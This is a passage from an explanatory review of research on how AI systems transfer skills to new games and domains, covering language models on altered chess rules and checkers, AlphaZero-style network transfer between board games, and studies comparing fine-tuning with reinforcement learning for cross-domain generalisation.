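The comparison also doesn't separate difficulty from novelty. Leela Chess Zero, a strong neural-network engine, made no illegal moves, but its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 centipawns across the three sets. Some of the language models' extra loss may therefore come from harder positions.

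### Why the specialist broke fewer rules

The specialist transformer made legal moves on at least 90% of every unfamiliar set, while the general models at their lowest reasoning settings did so on 28% to 48% of random boards. The two tests are not equally hard, because much of the specialist's test left out check, the situation in which the language models failed most. Neither side is in check in a starting position or on the boards crowded with knights and rooks. Pleiss and colleagues suggest testing specialist chess transformers on structurally new positions like theirs, which would allow a fairer comparison.

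Some of the gap is probably real. The specialist receives the board as 77 tokens, with each square always in the same position, so it doesn't have to count empty squares. It was also trained on more than 2.5 billion examples, counting repeats, and an illegal move was never the right answer. It could therefore learn to pick out legal moves in a single pass through the network. The general models have to reconstruct the board from text first. GPT-5's results with reasoning suggest that it could apply the rules but needed many written steps to do so.

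A model trained on chess positions does not necessarily learn to make legal moves in new ones. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained small models with 25 million parameters on positions and best moves. A model trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions made legal moves in 98.5% of new puzzle positions, while one trained on 54,681 positions from games between engines did so in 28.3%. Tang attributes the difference to the kind of positions in the training data. A lack of variety could explain it just as well, because the weaker model was trained on about 240 times fewer distinct positions, repeated thousands of times.

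An external program that checks moves can make up for much of what a model lacks. Tang also tested RedPajama, a general language model with 3 billion parameters, which made legal moves in 19.3% of positions. With ten attempts, it found at least one legal move in 50.8%. When a program explained after each attempt why the move was wrong, the figure rose to 95.3%. Most of the gain came from the feedback rather than the extra attempts, although the checking program, not the model, applied the rules. The Idris study did not compare feedback with extra attempts.

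### Atomic chess

A new rule can also make a good move bad without making it illegal. In atomic chess, each capture causes an explosion that destroys neighbouring pieces. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti selected 200 positions in which the best move in normal chess is a severe blunder in atomic chess. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the same positions under both sets of rules and measured how much each model's move reduced the chance of winning.

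The average reduction was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large under atomic rules. More reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it. Performance collapsed when the prompt left out the atomic rule, so the models were making some use of it. The models repeatedly worked out in their written reasoning that a move would backfire, then played it anyway. These errors differ from those on random boards because the model had applied the rule correctly but failed to act on the result.

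Co and Konuganti tested the worst case by selecting positions where the two games conflict. They report that the effect is hidden in positions they did not select this way. Mistakes may also do more damage in atomic chess, whoever is playing, and a human baseline would help to show how much more. The result is good evidence that old habits interfere when they conflict with a new rule, but it doesn't measure how well these models play atomic chess in general.

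### Newer models

Newer results for the successors to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 come from ordinary games and puzzles rather than random boards. *ChessBench* (2026), a July note on a York University website, lists scores from a public leaderboard. One score is the share of legal moves multiplied by the share of games without an illegal move. GPT-5.4 scored 0.915, GPT-5.5 0.890, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.810 and Claude Fable 5 0.764. Neither share can exceed 1, so at most 8.5% of GPT-5.4's games contained an illegal move.

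Claude wrote the note, which doesn't explain how the games were played, so these numbers need checking against the leaderboard's own data. Claude argues that the models lose track of the board. The scores fit that explanation, but a model that knew where every piece stood and made mistakes working out the legal moves would produce the same scores.

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, largely removed the question of legality by listing the legal moves in the prompt. They used 559 Lichess puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move was right:

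| Model | Puzzles solved | Illegal moves | Tokens written per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.4% | 0.2% | 944 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 31.9% | 9.0% | 8,227 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | 0.5% | 1,529 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 4.9% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 1.3% | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 2.5% | 12 |

Lesort and colleagues note that some of the remaining illegal moves may be formatting errors. Even with few illegal moves left, the best model failed almost half the puzzles, some of which may have been in its training data. The models tested were mostly cheaper ones, and the strongest models might do better.

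The models that wrote long answers solved more puzzles than those that answered immediately, although the two groups also differ in other ways. *LLM Chess* (2025), which had language models play whole games, found a similar divide between reasoning models and others. Full games also remain difficult. In *ChessArena* (2026), none of 13 language models beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at human amateur level, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

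## Testing transfer from chess to checkers and to newly invented games

Chess960 and Horde change the starting position or the goal of chess but keep its pieces and their moves. Checkers keeps the board and changes almost everything else. The table uses the English rules of checkers:

| | Chess | Checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 8 × 8, all 64 squares | 8 × 8, only the 32 dark squares |
| Turns | Players alternate and see everything | The same |
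| Pieces per side | 16, of six kinds | 12, all alike at the start |
| Ordinary move | Depends on the piece | One square diagonally, and only forwards until the piece becomes a king |
| Capture | Move onto the enemy piece's square | Jump over the enemy piece to the empty square behind it, then keep jumping if possible |
| Must a player capture? | Only if there is no other legal move | Yes, whenever possible |
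| Goal | Checkmate the king | Capture or block every enemy piece |
| A player who cannot move | Draws, unless in check | Loses |

Looking ahead is useful in both games, but it leads to different plans because capturing is optional in chess and compulsory in checkers. A checkers player can therefore give up one piece to pull an opposing piece out of position and then capture two.

To show transfer, a chess player has to do better at checkers than a similar player who never learned chess.

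### What could carry over in three kinds of system

The chess transformer that Mészáros and her co-authors trained can choose only moves that some chess piece could make. It can choose a checkers jump from c3 to e5, which a bishop could make, but not a triple jump from a1 through c3 and e5 to c7, because no chess piece can go from a1 to c7 in one move. The input also has no symbol for a checkers piece, and if the pieces were entered as pawns, the network would treat them as pawns. A score of zero on checkers would therefore be weak evidence about what the network learned from chess, because its input cannot properly represent the problem.

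DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. Given a position, its neural network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to decide which continuations to explore. Training adjusts the network to predict the result of the game and the moves that the search explored most.

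None of these steps is specific to chess, so the same method worked for all three games, but each game had its own network. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) note in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* that programs of this type generally start from scratch for every new game. AlphaZero's success therefore shows that its learning method is general, but not that anything a network learns from chess helps it play Go.

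A language model can take the rules of checkers as input and write a triple jump as output, so the input and output formats pose no problem. However, its training data also includes text about checkers. If it plays well, it may be recalling checkers games, applying the rules in the prompt or using something it learned from chess. To tell these apart, researchers would have to train one model with chess texts and another without them, and remove texts about checkers from both training sets.

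### Moving a trained network to another game

Soemers and his co-authors gave AlphaZero-style networks a common set of inputs and outputs across games by using Ludii, a program that describes more than 500 board games in one language. Ludii represents each position as a stack of grids. One grid might mark where a player's pieces of a certain kind stand, and another where the last move ended. The network scans these grids through a three-by-three window, so the same parameters work on a board of any size.

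The possible moves also form a stack of grids. In games where pieces move, 49 grids distinguish moves by how far they go in each direction, so a diagonal jump of two squares has its own grid. When two games have different pieces, the software matches the pieces by name or, if that fails, by how similar their rules are.

This method could in principle transfer a chess network to checkers, but the researchers tested neither game. The most similar game they tested was Konane, a Hawaiian game in which pieces capture by jumping, and for that game they changed only the size of the board.

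They trained each network for 20 hours. The transferred network then played 300 games of the new game against a network that had trained on it directly, so a score of 50% means that the two were equally strong. Afterwards, the transferred network trained for another 20 hours on the new game and they played again. Some of the results:

| Trained on | Moved to | Score without retraining | Score after retraining |
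|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 9 × 9 | Hex, 13 × 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Hex, 13 × 13 | Hex, 9 × 9 | 0.7% | 27.7% |
| Konane, 8 × 8 | Konane, 12 × 12 | 100% | 98.3% |
| Hex, 11 × 11 | Misère Hex, 11 × 11 | 0% | 98.3% |
| Gomoku (five in a row) | Connect6 (six in a row, two stones per turn) | 36.7% | 95.0% |
| Minishogi (5 × 5 board) | Shogi | 97.0% | 86.7% |
| Hasami Shogi | Shogi | 52.7% | 89.0% |
| Diagonal Hex, 13 × 13 | Hex, 13 × 13 | 0% | 0% |

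In Hex, the player who connects opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces wins, whereas in Misère Hex that player loses. The Hex network had been trained to make this connection, so it lost every game of Misère Hex before retraining, but won almost all of them afterwards. It still scored 93% when the researchers reset its final layers before retraining, which suggests that the earlier layers had learned something useful for both games. A chess network could likewise fail completely at checkers before retraining and still learn it faster than an untrained network.

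### How much of this is transfer?

The scores without retraining depend heavily on the opponent. Training is slower on a large board, so a network completes fewer training rounds in 20 hours. The perfect score on the larger Hex board may therefore reflect a weak opponent as much as good transfer. Hasami Shogi has only one kind of piece and a different way of capturing from shogi, yet a network trained on it scored 52.7% at shogi. Its opponent, the network trained on shogi itself, was probably still poor.

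Search also helped the transferred networks. Both players explored 800 continuations per move, and the software supplied the legal moves, so no network could break the rules. Soemers and colleagues did not test an untrained network with the same search, which would have shown how much of a score like 36.7% came from search alone.

The retrained network has had 40 hours of training in total, and the network it is compared with has had 20. This comparison fairly tests whether training on the earlier game helped at all. It doesn't show that someone who wants a good Connect6 network should spend the first 20 hours on Gomoku, because 40 hours of Connect6 might work better.

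Individual results also vary widely between training runs. Soemers and colleagues repeated the transfers between different games, this time with networks of equal size. The networks for Diagonal Hex and Hex were already the same size, so for them the second experiment effectively repeated the first. A network moved from Diagonal Hex on a 7 × 7 board to Hex on an 11 × 11 board scored 15.3% the first time and 56.3% the second. With 300 games, Hoeffding's margin is about 8 points, so most of this difference must come from the training.

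The overall pattern is more reliable. The tables contain 150 transfers between variants of the same game, counting each direction separately. After retraining, the transferred network scored above 60% in 66 of them and below 40% in only 8. Most transfers between different games scored close to 0% before retraining, but many did well after it.

*Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2024) is a short summary of their later journal article. It describes 150 pairs of variants from nine games and reaches the same mixed conclusion. The nine games and the number of pairs match the earlier tables, so the two publications probably share most of their evidence.

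### When earlier training hurts

Earlier training can leave a network worse off than no earlier training at all, an effect called negative transfer. The clearest cases are transfers from Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal connections count, to ordinary Hex. In both experiments, networks first trained on 13 × 13 and 19 × 19 Diagonal Hex boards scored 0% at Hex on a 13 × 13 board even after retraining, while a network first trained on a 7 × 7 board scored over 99% at the same task.

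Soemers and colleagues suggest that the rules for connecting pieces may be too different. They also note that some versions of Diagonal Hex often end in a draw, which is impossible in Hex, so the network's estimates of who will win start out badly wrong. Since these networks learn from their own games, wrong estimates at the start could also produce bad training data. The researchers tested this on the variants by resetting the final layers, which makes the first games more random, but overall it changed little.

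Chess and checkers also differ in whether a game is drawn when a player cannot move. A direct test of transfer would need several training runs and two comparisons. Networks trained on chess, networks trained on an unrelated game such as Go, and untrained networks would all receive the same checkers training. If the chess networks learned faster than the untrained ones but no faster than the Go networks, the advantage would come from practice at board games in general.

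### Language models that read the rules as logic

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tests whether language models can apply the rules of 35 games, including chess and several versions of checkers. In general game playing research, a program receives the rules of a game only when it is about to play. The rules are written in a logical language that describes each position as a list of facts, such as which piece stands on which square. After every move, a fact remains true only if a rule carries it forward.

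The table gives the share of answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, got exactly right:

| Game | Next position, from a given position | All legal moves | Position one move after the start | Position five moves after the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 85% | 15% | 60% | 65% |
| Checkers | 100% | 80% | 100% | 65% |
| Checkers, "must jump" version | 100% | 100% | 85% | 75% |
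| Checkers, small board | 100% | 90% | 0% | 5% |
| Checkers, tiny board | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last column tests whether the model can write down every fact about the position after five given moves. It doesn't test choosing good moves, so the very low scores on smaller boards don't show that the model plays checkers badly there. The model could list the legal moves on the small boards at least as well as on the standard one, and it always got the next position right when it was given the current one. It failed only when it had to work out the starting position from the rules, and then it failed after a single move.

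This is probably because the rule files for the small boards list both black and white squares at the start, but the rules carry only the black squares forward. Under a literal reading, the white squares no longer exist after the first move. Świechowski and colleagues report that language models often kept the white squares, but the researchers don't connect this error with the low scores.

A second measure in the study supports the connection. It divides the number of facts that appear in both the model's answer and the correct one by the number that appear in either. Suppose the correct position has b facts about black squares and k others, and the model adds b facts about white squares. The overlap is then

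$$\frac{b+k}{2b+k}$$

which is slightly more than one half. One move after the start, the measured overlap was 0.51 on the small board and 0.53 on the tiny one.

The low scores are therefore evidence that the model failed to follow the rules literally, but not that it knows less about checkers on a small board. Similarly, in a trading game whose author had accidentally left out two rules, the models applied the missing rules without mentioning it, although Gemini 2.5 Pro could identify the omission when asked about it.

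Świechowski and colleagues also replaced all the names in the rules, so that a model could not rely on what it had read about rooks or captures. Five moves after the start, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score over the 35 games was 73% with the original names and 64% with random strings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Unrelated dictionary words lowered the score to 52%. GPT-OSS 120B, a model with downloadable parameters, fell from 39% to 8% with random strings, so it seems to have depended much more on familiar names.

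On standard checkers, Gemini's score rose from 65% to 95% when random strings replaced the names. The scores are all multiples of 5%, which suggests only 20 test cases per game and a margin of error of about 30 points. Scores on the small boards stayed at 0–5% under every set of names, as expected if the white squares caused the failures.

The renaming makes simple recall less likely, but a model might still recognise checkers from the structure of its rules. All the tasks are about what the rules allow, so they don't show whether the models could play any of these games well.

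### Turning a new game into a program

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in ordinary English and records of five games played with random moves. The model then wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, updates the position and detects the end of the game. Automatic tests compared the program with the records, and the model corrected it until it passed or ran out of attempts. Monte Carlo tree search then used the program to choose moves, simulating 1,000 continuations for each move.

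Four of the ten games were new: generalized tic-tac-toe, generalized chess, Quadranto and Hand of War. The researchers invented them for the study and counted a game as new if no source code for it exists on the internet. In the five games without hidden information, including generalized tic-tac-toe and generalized chess, the model wrote a correct program every time. For the other five, the table gives the share of test steps that the program predicted correctly and the average number of calls to the model. The example games for these five included the hidden cards.

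| Game | New? | Steps predicted correctly | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | No | 99.8% | 4 |
| Bargaining | No | 98.3% | 23 |
| Gin rummy | No | 74.6% | 500 |
| Quadranto | Yes | 100% | 6 |
| Hand of War | Yes | 98.1% | 144 |

Intricate rules caused the model more trouble than unfamiliar ones. Gin rummy was by far the hardest game, although the model's training data must have included a lot about it. Lehrach and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the scoring, which has several stages, each with its own conditions.

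When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose its own moves, the program with search beat or matched it in nine of the ten games, all except Hand of War. This is only weak evidence about new games in particular, because the program had the same advantage in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, and only the program had a search algorithm. As with GPT-5.4's Brainfuck generators, the model could work in a familiar programming language. It transferred the skill of programming from a description, which a player can apply to checkers without having learned chess.

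### Hidden rules and the effect of practice

All these tests supplied the language models with the rules. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) withholds them, as does ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Players have to discover the rules of its 20 text-based games by trying things out, and some rules deliberately contradict common expectations. In one office game, working hard does not lead to promotion, but stealing a colleague's lunch helps. A player who relies on what is usually true will do badly, as the language models did in atomic chess.

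Each model played each game five times, or ten times for the five hardest games, and the researchers repeated the series in three separate trials. The model's parameters stayed the same, but it could keep notes from one attempt to the next. Scores for all games are on a common scale, and the five hardest games make up half the total. The gain is the average score on the last two or three attempts minus the average on the first two or three.

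| Player | Best attempt | Average of all attempts | Gain with practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Top human player | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Top five human players | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |

To check that the gains came from experience, Li and colleagues ran the models with no memory of earlier attempts. Claude Opus 5 lost 5.1 points over time without memory but gained 11.4 with a full record of earlier attempts. Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points without memory and 16.9 with the record. More attempts alone did not help, so these models had learned something about the games while playing.

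The comparison with people is less clear. Li and colleagues stress that the top human players reached higher scores than the best model, but they selected these players by their best scores, which favours the players on that measure. Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher average than the top player. The table does not show how an ordinary person would do.

The records of play show two ways in which learning went wrong. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one agent generalised too far from a single failed combination and wrote itself a rule against many similar ones, including one that would have worked. In another game, an agent worked out which rooms of a haunted inn were safe for which guests, but filled them without planning ahead and left a later guest with nowhere safe to stay. As in the chess tests, knowing the rules was not enough to play well.

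Half of the games change their characters, objects or layout between attempts but keep the same underlying rule. An agent that has only memorised a successful series of moves gets little help from it in these games. Li and colleagues report that agents can learn more slowly in them, and that the slowdown tends to be larger for weaker models.

### How new is a new game?

A designer could combine the jumps of checkers with the pieces of shogi to make a game that nobody has played. The training data could not contain this game, but nearly every part of it would be familiar, including the squares, the alternating turns and capturing. Generalized chess, judging by its name, is new in much the same way. Someone could reasonably describe such a game as a new combination of familiar parts rather than a new task.

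The 2019 puzzle game Baba Is You differs from most board games in a more basic way, because the player can change the rules during play. Words lie on the board as blocks, and the player makes rules by pushing them into lines. If the blocks FLAG, IS and WIN form a line, touching the flag wins the level, and pushing one of them away cancels the rule. Experience with other games still helps with tasks such as planning a route, but a player who assumes that the rules stay fixed will get stuck.

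van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn (2025), in *Baba is LLM*, tested six language models on 14 fairly easy levels. GPT-4o did best. It usually described the level correctly and often proposed a reasonable solution, but the moves it wrote down frequently did not match that solution. On two levels, it wanted to break rules that the player had no way of breaking. The models are now about two years old, so the result is no guide to what current ones can do.

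As a whole game, the checkers–shogi mixture is newer than Baba Is You, because no one could have written about the mixture, while a language model may have been trained on solutions to Baba Is You levels. But the parts of Baba Is You are newer, because its structure is unusual and the mixture's is familiar.

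## Checking whether training in one domain improves another

A network trained on Gomoku may learn Connect6 faster than an untrained one. Post-training a large language model on mathematics may likewise improve its programming, or it may make the model worse at following instructions.

### The experiment and its control

The basic experiment starts with one base model and tests it on several subjects. Researchers then post-train a copy on one subject and repeat all the tests. A second copy, the control, gets the same amount of training on an unrelated subject, with answers of similar length in the same format. These scores are made up:

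| Test | Base model | After training on chess | After training on geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| Checkers puzzles | 30% | 45% | 36% |
| School mathematics | 50% | 62% | 62% |

The rise from 20% to 60% shows that the model got better at chess puzzles, but it could have made the same gain by learning patterns that are useless everywhere else. Mathematics scores rose by 12 points, but they rose just as much after training on geography, so that gain can't be attributed to chess. Only the 9-point difference in checkers, between 45% and 36%, is evidence of transfer from chess.

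Training a model on geography can raise its mathematics score by teaching it to put answers where the grading program looks for them. Suppose a model gets 80% of mathematics questions right but puts only half its answers in the expected place. It scores 40%. If training raises that half to 90%, the score rises to 72%, although the model knows no more mathematics than before. Training can also teach a model to write out more steps, which helps in every subject that needs them.

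Very little training may be enough to improve reasoning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning performance. The model is very unlikely to have learned the subject from those examples.

### New rules for cards and directions

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of post-training on altered tasks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers, while reinforcement learning (RL) rewards the model's own correct answers.

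In one task, the model has to make 24 from four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the new rule. For a king, a 6 and two 4s, the solution changes from 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 to 4 × (13 − 6) − 4. In the other task, the model follows directions through a city. It answered with compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test.

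Both methods started from the same version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which had already had some fine-tuning, and used equal amounts of computation. The table gives success under the new rule, which for navigation means the share of correct steps:

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown in a picture | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
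| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with street images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Fine-tuning lowered performance more than RL raised it on every task, and lowered it by far the most in navigation. The 1.3% score there is good evidence that the model stopped adapting to its instructions, but weak evidence about how well it understands routes. A model that keeps answering "north" when only "left" and "right" are allowed would score close to zero however well it understood the route.

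RL also depended on repeated feedback and initial fine-tuning. A program checked each attempt and returned the result, and the model could then revise its answer. RL raised the score under the new card rule by 5.99 points with ten checks, but by only 0.48 with one. Without the initial fine-tuning, every RL run on the card game failed because the base model's rambling answers were impossible to grade.

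*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, 2025) attributes much of SFT's failure to generalise to instructions that never change during training. If every prompt states that a king counts as 10, a model can ignore that sentence without making more training errors, just as the small addition model could ignore the thousands digits. When Lin varied the instructions, fine-tuned models handled new ones. SFT with both varied instructions and written reasoning steps matched or surpassed RL on Lin's benchmarks, which included harder arithmetic and larger puzzles.

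### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on entirely different subjects rather than on altered rules. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate worked solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and rewarded another for correct final answers.

| Test | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
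|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising invented claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies improved greatly at mathematics, but the fine-tuned one got worse at programming and at following instructions. The copy trained with RL improved on every test in the table. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 published reasoning models and found the same general pattern.

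Some of these changes are probably in the form of the answers. The planning score jumped to between 65 and 70 for all the trained copies, including one that imitated short solutions and hardly improved at mathematics. Without planning, the average on the other three reasoning tests (science, programming and medical questions) rose by 9.5 points after RL and by 0.9 after SFT. On HaluEval, which asks for a yes-or-no judgement, the fine-tuned model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Ignorance can't explain its fall to 2.3, because if it had always answered yes or no, reversing every answer would give nearly 98.

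The experiment compares two methods of training on mathematics and has no control trained on another subject. It is therefore stronger evidence that RL does less damage than the other method, and weaker evidence that training on mathematics in particular improves science or programming.

Huan and colleagues propose measuring transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the relative gain in mathematics. The sign of this index is informative, but its size can be misleading. The copy trained on short solutions scores 741.5% for other reasoning tasks, against 79.6% for the one trained with RL, mainly because the first copy gained so little in mathematics.

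### Why imitation moves a model further

The usual explanation is that imitation moves a model further from its starting point. If π₀(y) is the probability of an answer y before training and π(y) its probability afterwards, one measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Suppose a base model solves an equation by factoring 60% of the time, solves it with a formula 1% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 39%. A model that perfectly imitates example answers that all use the formula ends up at a distance of log(1/0.01), or about 4.6, from the base model. If RL instead rewards every correct answer and raises both methods in proportion, to 98.4% and 1.6%, the distance is log(1/0.61), or about 0.5. Both models are always right, but RL has moved its model only about a ninth as far. Real training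 is messier, though RL can only reward answers that the model already sometimes produces.

In Huan and colleagues' measurements, RL changed the model's outputs less than SFT did. On instruction-following prompts, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after SFT on short solutions. When the prompt asked for a resignation email, the predictions of the model trained to imitate long solutions changed at 158 tokens, many of them words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", while the RL model's predictions changed at 14.

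In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose as a general rule that RL forgets less because, among the many ways to solve a new task, it tends to find those closest to the original model. They argue that a model's KL divergence from the original, measured on the new task, determines how much it forgets. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an R² of 0.96 for that relationship in their experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets. That corresponds to an R² of about 0.27, so KL divergence explained only about a quarter of the variation in forgetting.

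*Retaining by Doing* also reports that SFT causes less forgetting when the example answers come from a model trained with RL. This suggests that the source of the answers matters as well as the training method. Distance can explain only part of transfer, since a model that stayed at its starting point would forget nothing but also learn nothing.

### When fine-tuning does transfer

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, first reproduced the finding of weak transfer. After one pass through 20,480 mathematics examples, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics, little better elsewhere, and worse at following instructions. When training continued for eight passes, scores on several other subjects fell at first, then recovered and ended above those of the base model. A test when scores were lowest, which was also when the model's answers were longest,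 would have underestimated the final result.

They also varied what the model imitated:

| Training examples | Mathematics (AIME24) | Programming | Science (GPQA) | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same, with only the final solution | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
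| Mathematics with short human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Countdown is a simple game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. It involves almost no mathematical knowledge, but the training examples show how to try an approach, check it and backtrack. Training on these examples raised the AIME24 score by 27 points, whereas training on real mathematics problems without long reasoning raised it by only about 2.

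Another comparison comes close to the control in the chess and geography example. Ren and colleagues trained a copy on programming problems with long reasoning, and it scored 60.3% on AIME24, compared with 66.0% for the copy trained on mathematics. So about 46 points of the 51-point gain after mathematics training could be achieved without it. What transferred seems to have been mostly a way of working through problems. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so the 6-point difference between the two copies is uncertain.

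The benefit also depended on the model. Trained on the same examples, a 1.7-billion-parameter version made small gains or got worse. It kept writing very long answers, apparently copying the style of the reasoning without its substance.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, examined whether the comparison between RL and SFT was fair. In their RL training, a model saw eight of its own attempts at each problem, while SFT normally used one correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and averaged its scores on 12 general tests. RL raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8. With one answer per problem, SFT did worse than RL, but it caught up when it was given the same total number of attempts as RL, about 138,000. Most of these attempts had wrong final answers, though they may still contain useful steps.

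The best SFT mixture did better than RL on the general tests, but 90% of its examples came from the model already trained with RL, so creating it requires doing RL first. The larger datasets also contained more of the rarer solution methods, and the models used these methods more often on other subjects. This agrees with the experiments on small transformers, in which varied training data favoured general rules.

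Answer format is also a problem here. Three of the 12 tests account for about 8 of the 10 points that RL added to the average. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, the base model scored 9.2 and the model trained with RL scored 45.7, while some fine-tuned versions scored around 1. The test offers up to ten choices per question, so guessing should give about 10, and a score of 1 probably comes from answers that the grading program could not read.

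The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" describes some common training recipes fairly well but doesn't hold in general. Ren and colleagues found that SFT beat RL on five reasoning tests when both used the same questions and the same number of updates. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of total computation.

### What eight card games did to other abilities

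Wang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?*, tested whether training on one game affects play at others and whether it harms a model's other abilities. They fine-tuned three language models on moves by strong players, mostly game programs. They also trained separate copies of the models on each game, so the games a copy was not trained on serve as controls.

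DouDizhu and Guandan are Chinese games with similar rules for playing cards. Llama-3.1-8B won 15.5% of its DouDizhu games before training and 46.3% after training on Guandan. After training on any of the six less similar games, it won between 7% and 23%. The other two models showed the same pattern, so the gain seems to come from what the two games share. Training on DouDizhu did not produce a similar gain in Guandan, where all three models won at most 1% of rounds. This may be because Guandan is more complex.

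They then trained on all eight games together, with 3.1 million examples, and tested general abilities. Afterwards, they tried to repair the damage with 60,000 examples of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, plus 8,000 from the games:

| Model and test | Before | After the games | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 46.6 | 35.2 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming | 70.7 | 61.0 | 65.2 |
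| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 74.7 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| GLM-4-9B, mathematics | 52.4 | 37.2 | 41.0 |
| GLM-4-9B, programming | 76.2 | 39.6 | 68.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, following instructions | 69.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |

GLM-4-9B lost almost half its programming score but regained most of it after training on relatively few examples. It is unlikely to have relearned programming from scratch, so much of the ability was probably still there. The repair data contained no instruction-following examples, and both models got even worse at following instructions. A developer who had tested only mathematics and programming would have missed this decline.

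### Why one shifted test set is not enough

The result of a transfer experiment can therefore depend on which other tests the researchers choose. Boglioni and colleagues studied this problem with their eight inference datasets. A model that improves on the training task usually improves on related test sets too, so the scores rise together. That alone doesn't show that success on one shifted test predicts success on another.

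To remove this common cause, they saved scores at many points during fine-tuning and fitted a curve that predicts each shifted score from the in-domain score. The difference between actual and predicted score is the residual:

$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f^{d}(s_t^{\text{in}})$$

Here s is the score at time t, d is the shifted test set and f is the fitted curve. Suppose the curve predicts that a model scoring 80% in-domain will get 60% on test A and 55% on test B. If the model gets 64% and 52%, its residuals are +4 and −3 percentage points. If the residuals for A and B tend to have the same sign throughout training, the two tests measure something in common beyond ordinary progress. The correlation between the residuals is called a partial correlation.

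As mentioned earlier, these correlations followed no stable pattern from one model to another, and the pattern was no clearer for larger models. The final scores show how much this can matter. Both of these models were fine-tuned on SNLI:

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

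Testing only on SciTail would suggest that OPT generalises much better, but testing only on PAWS would suggest the opposite. The researchers could not establish whether the models' pretraining data included the test sets, so contamination may explain part of the difference.

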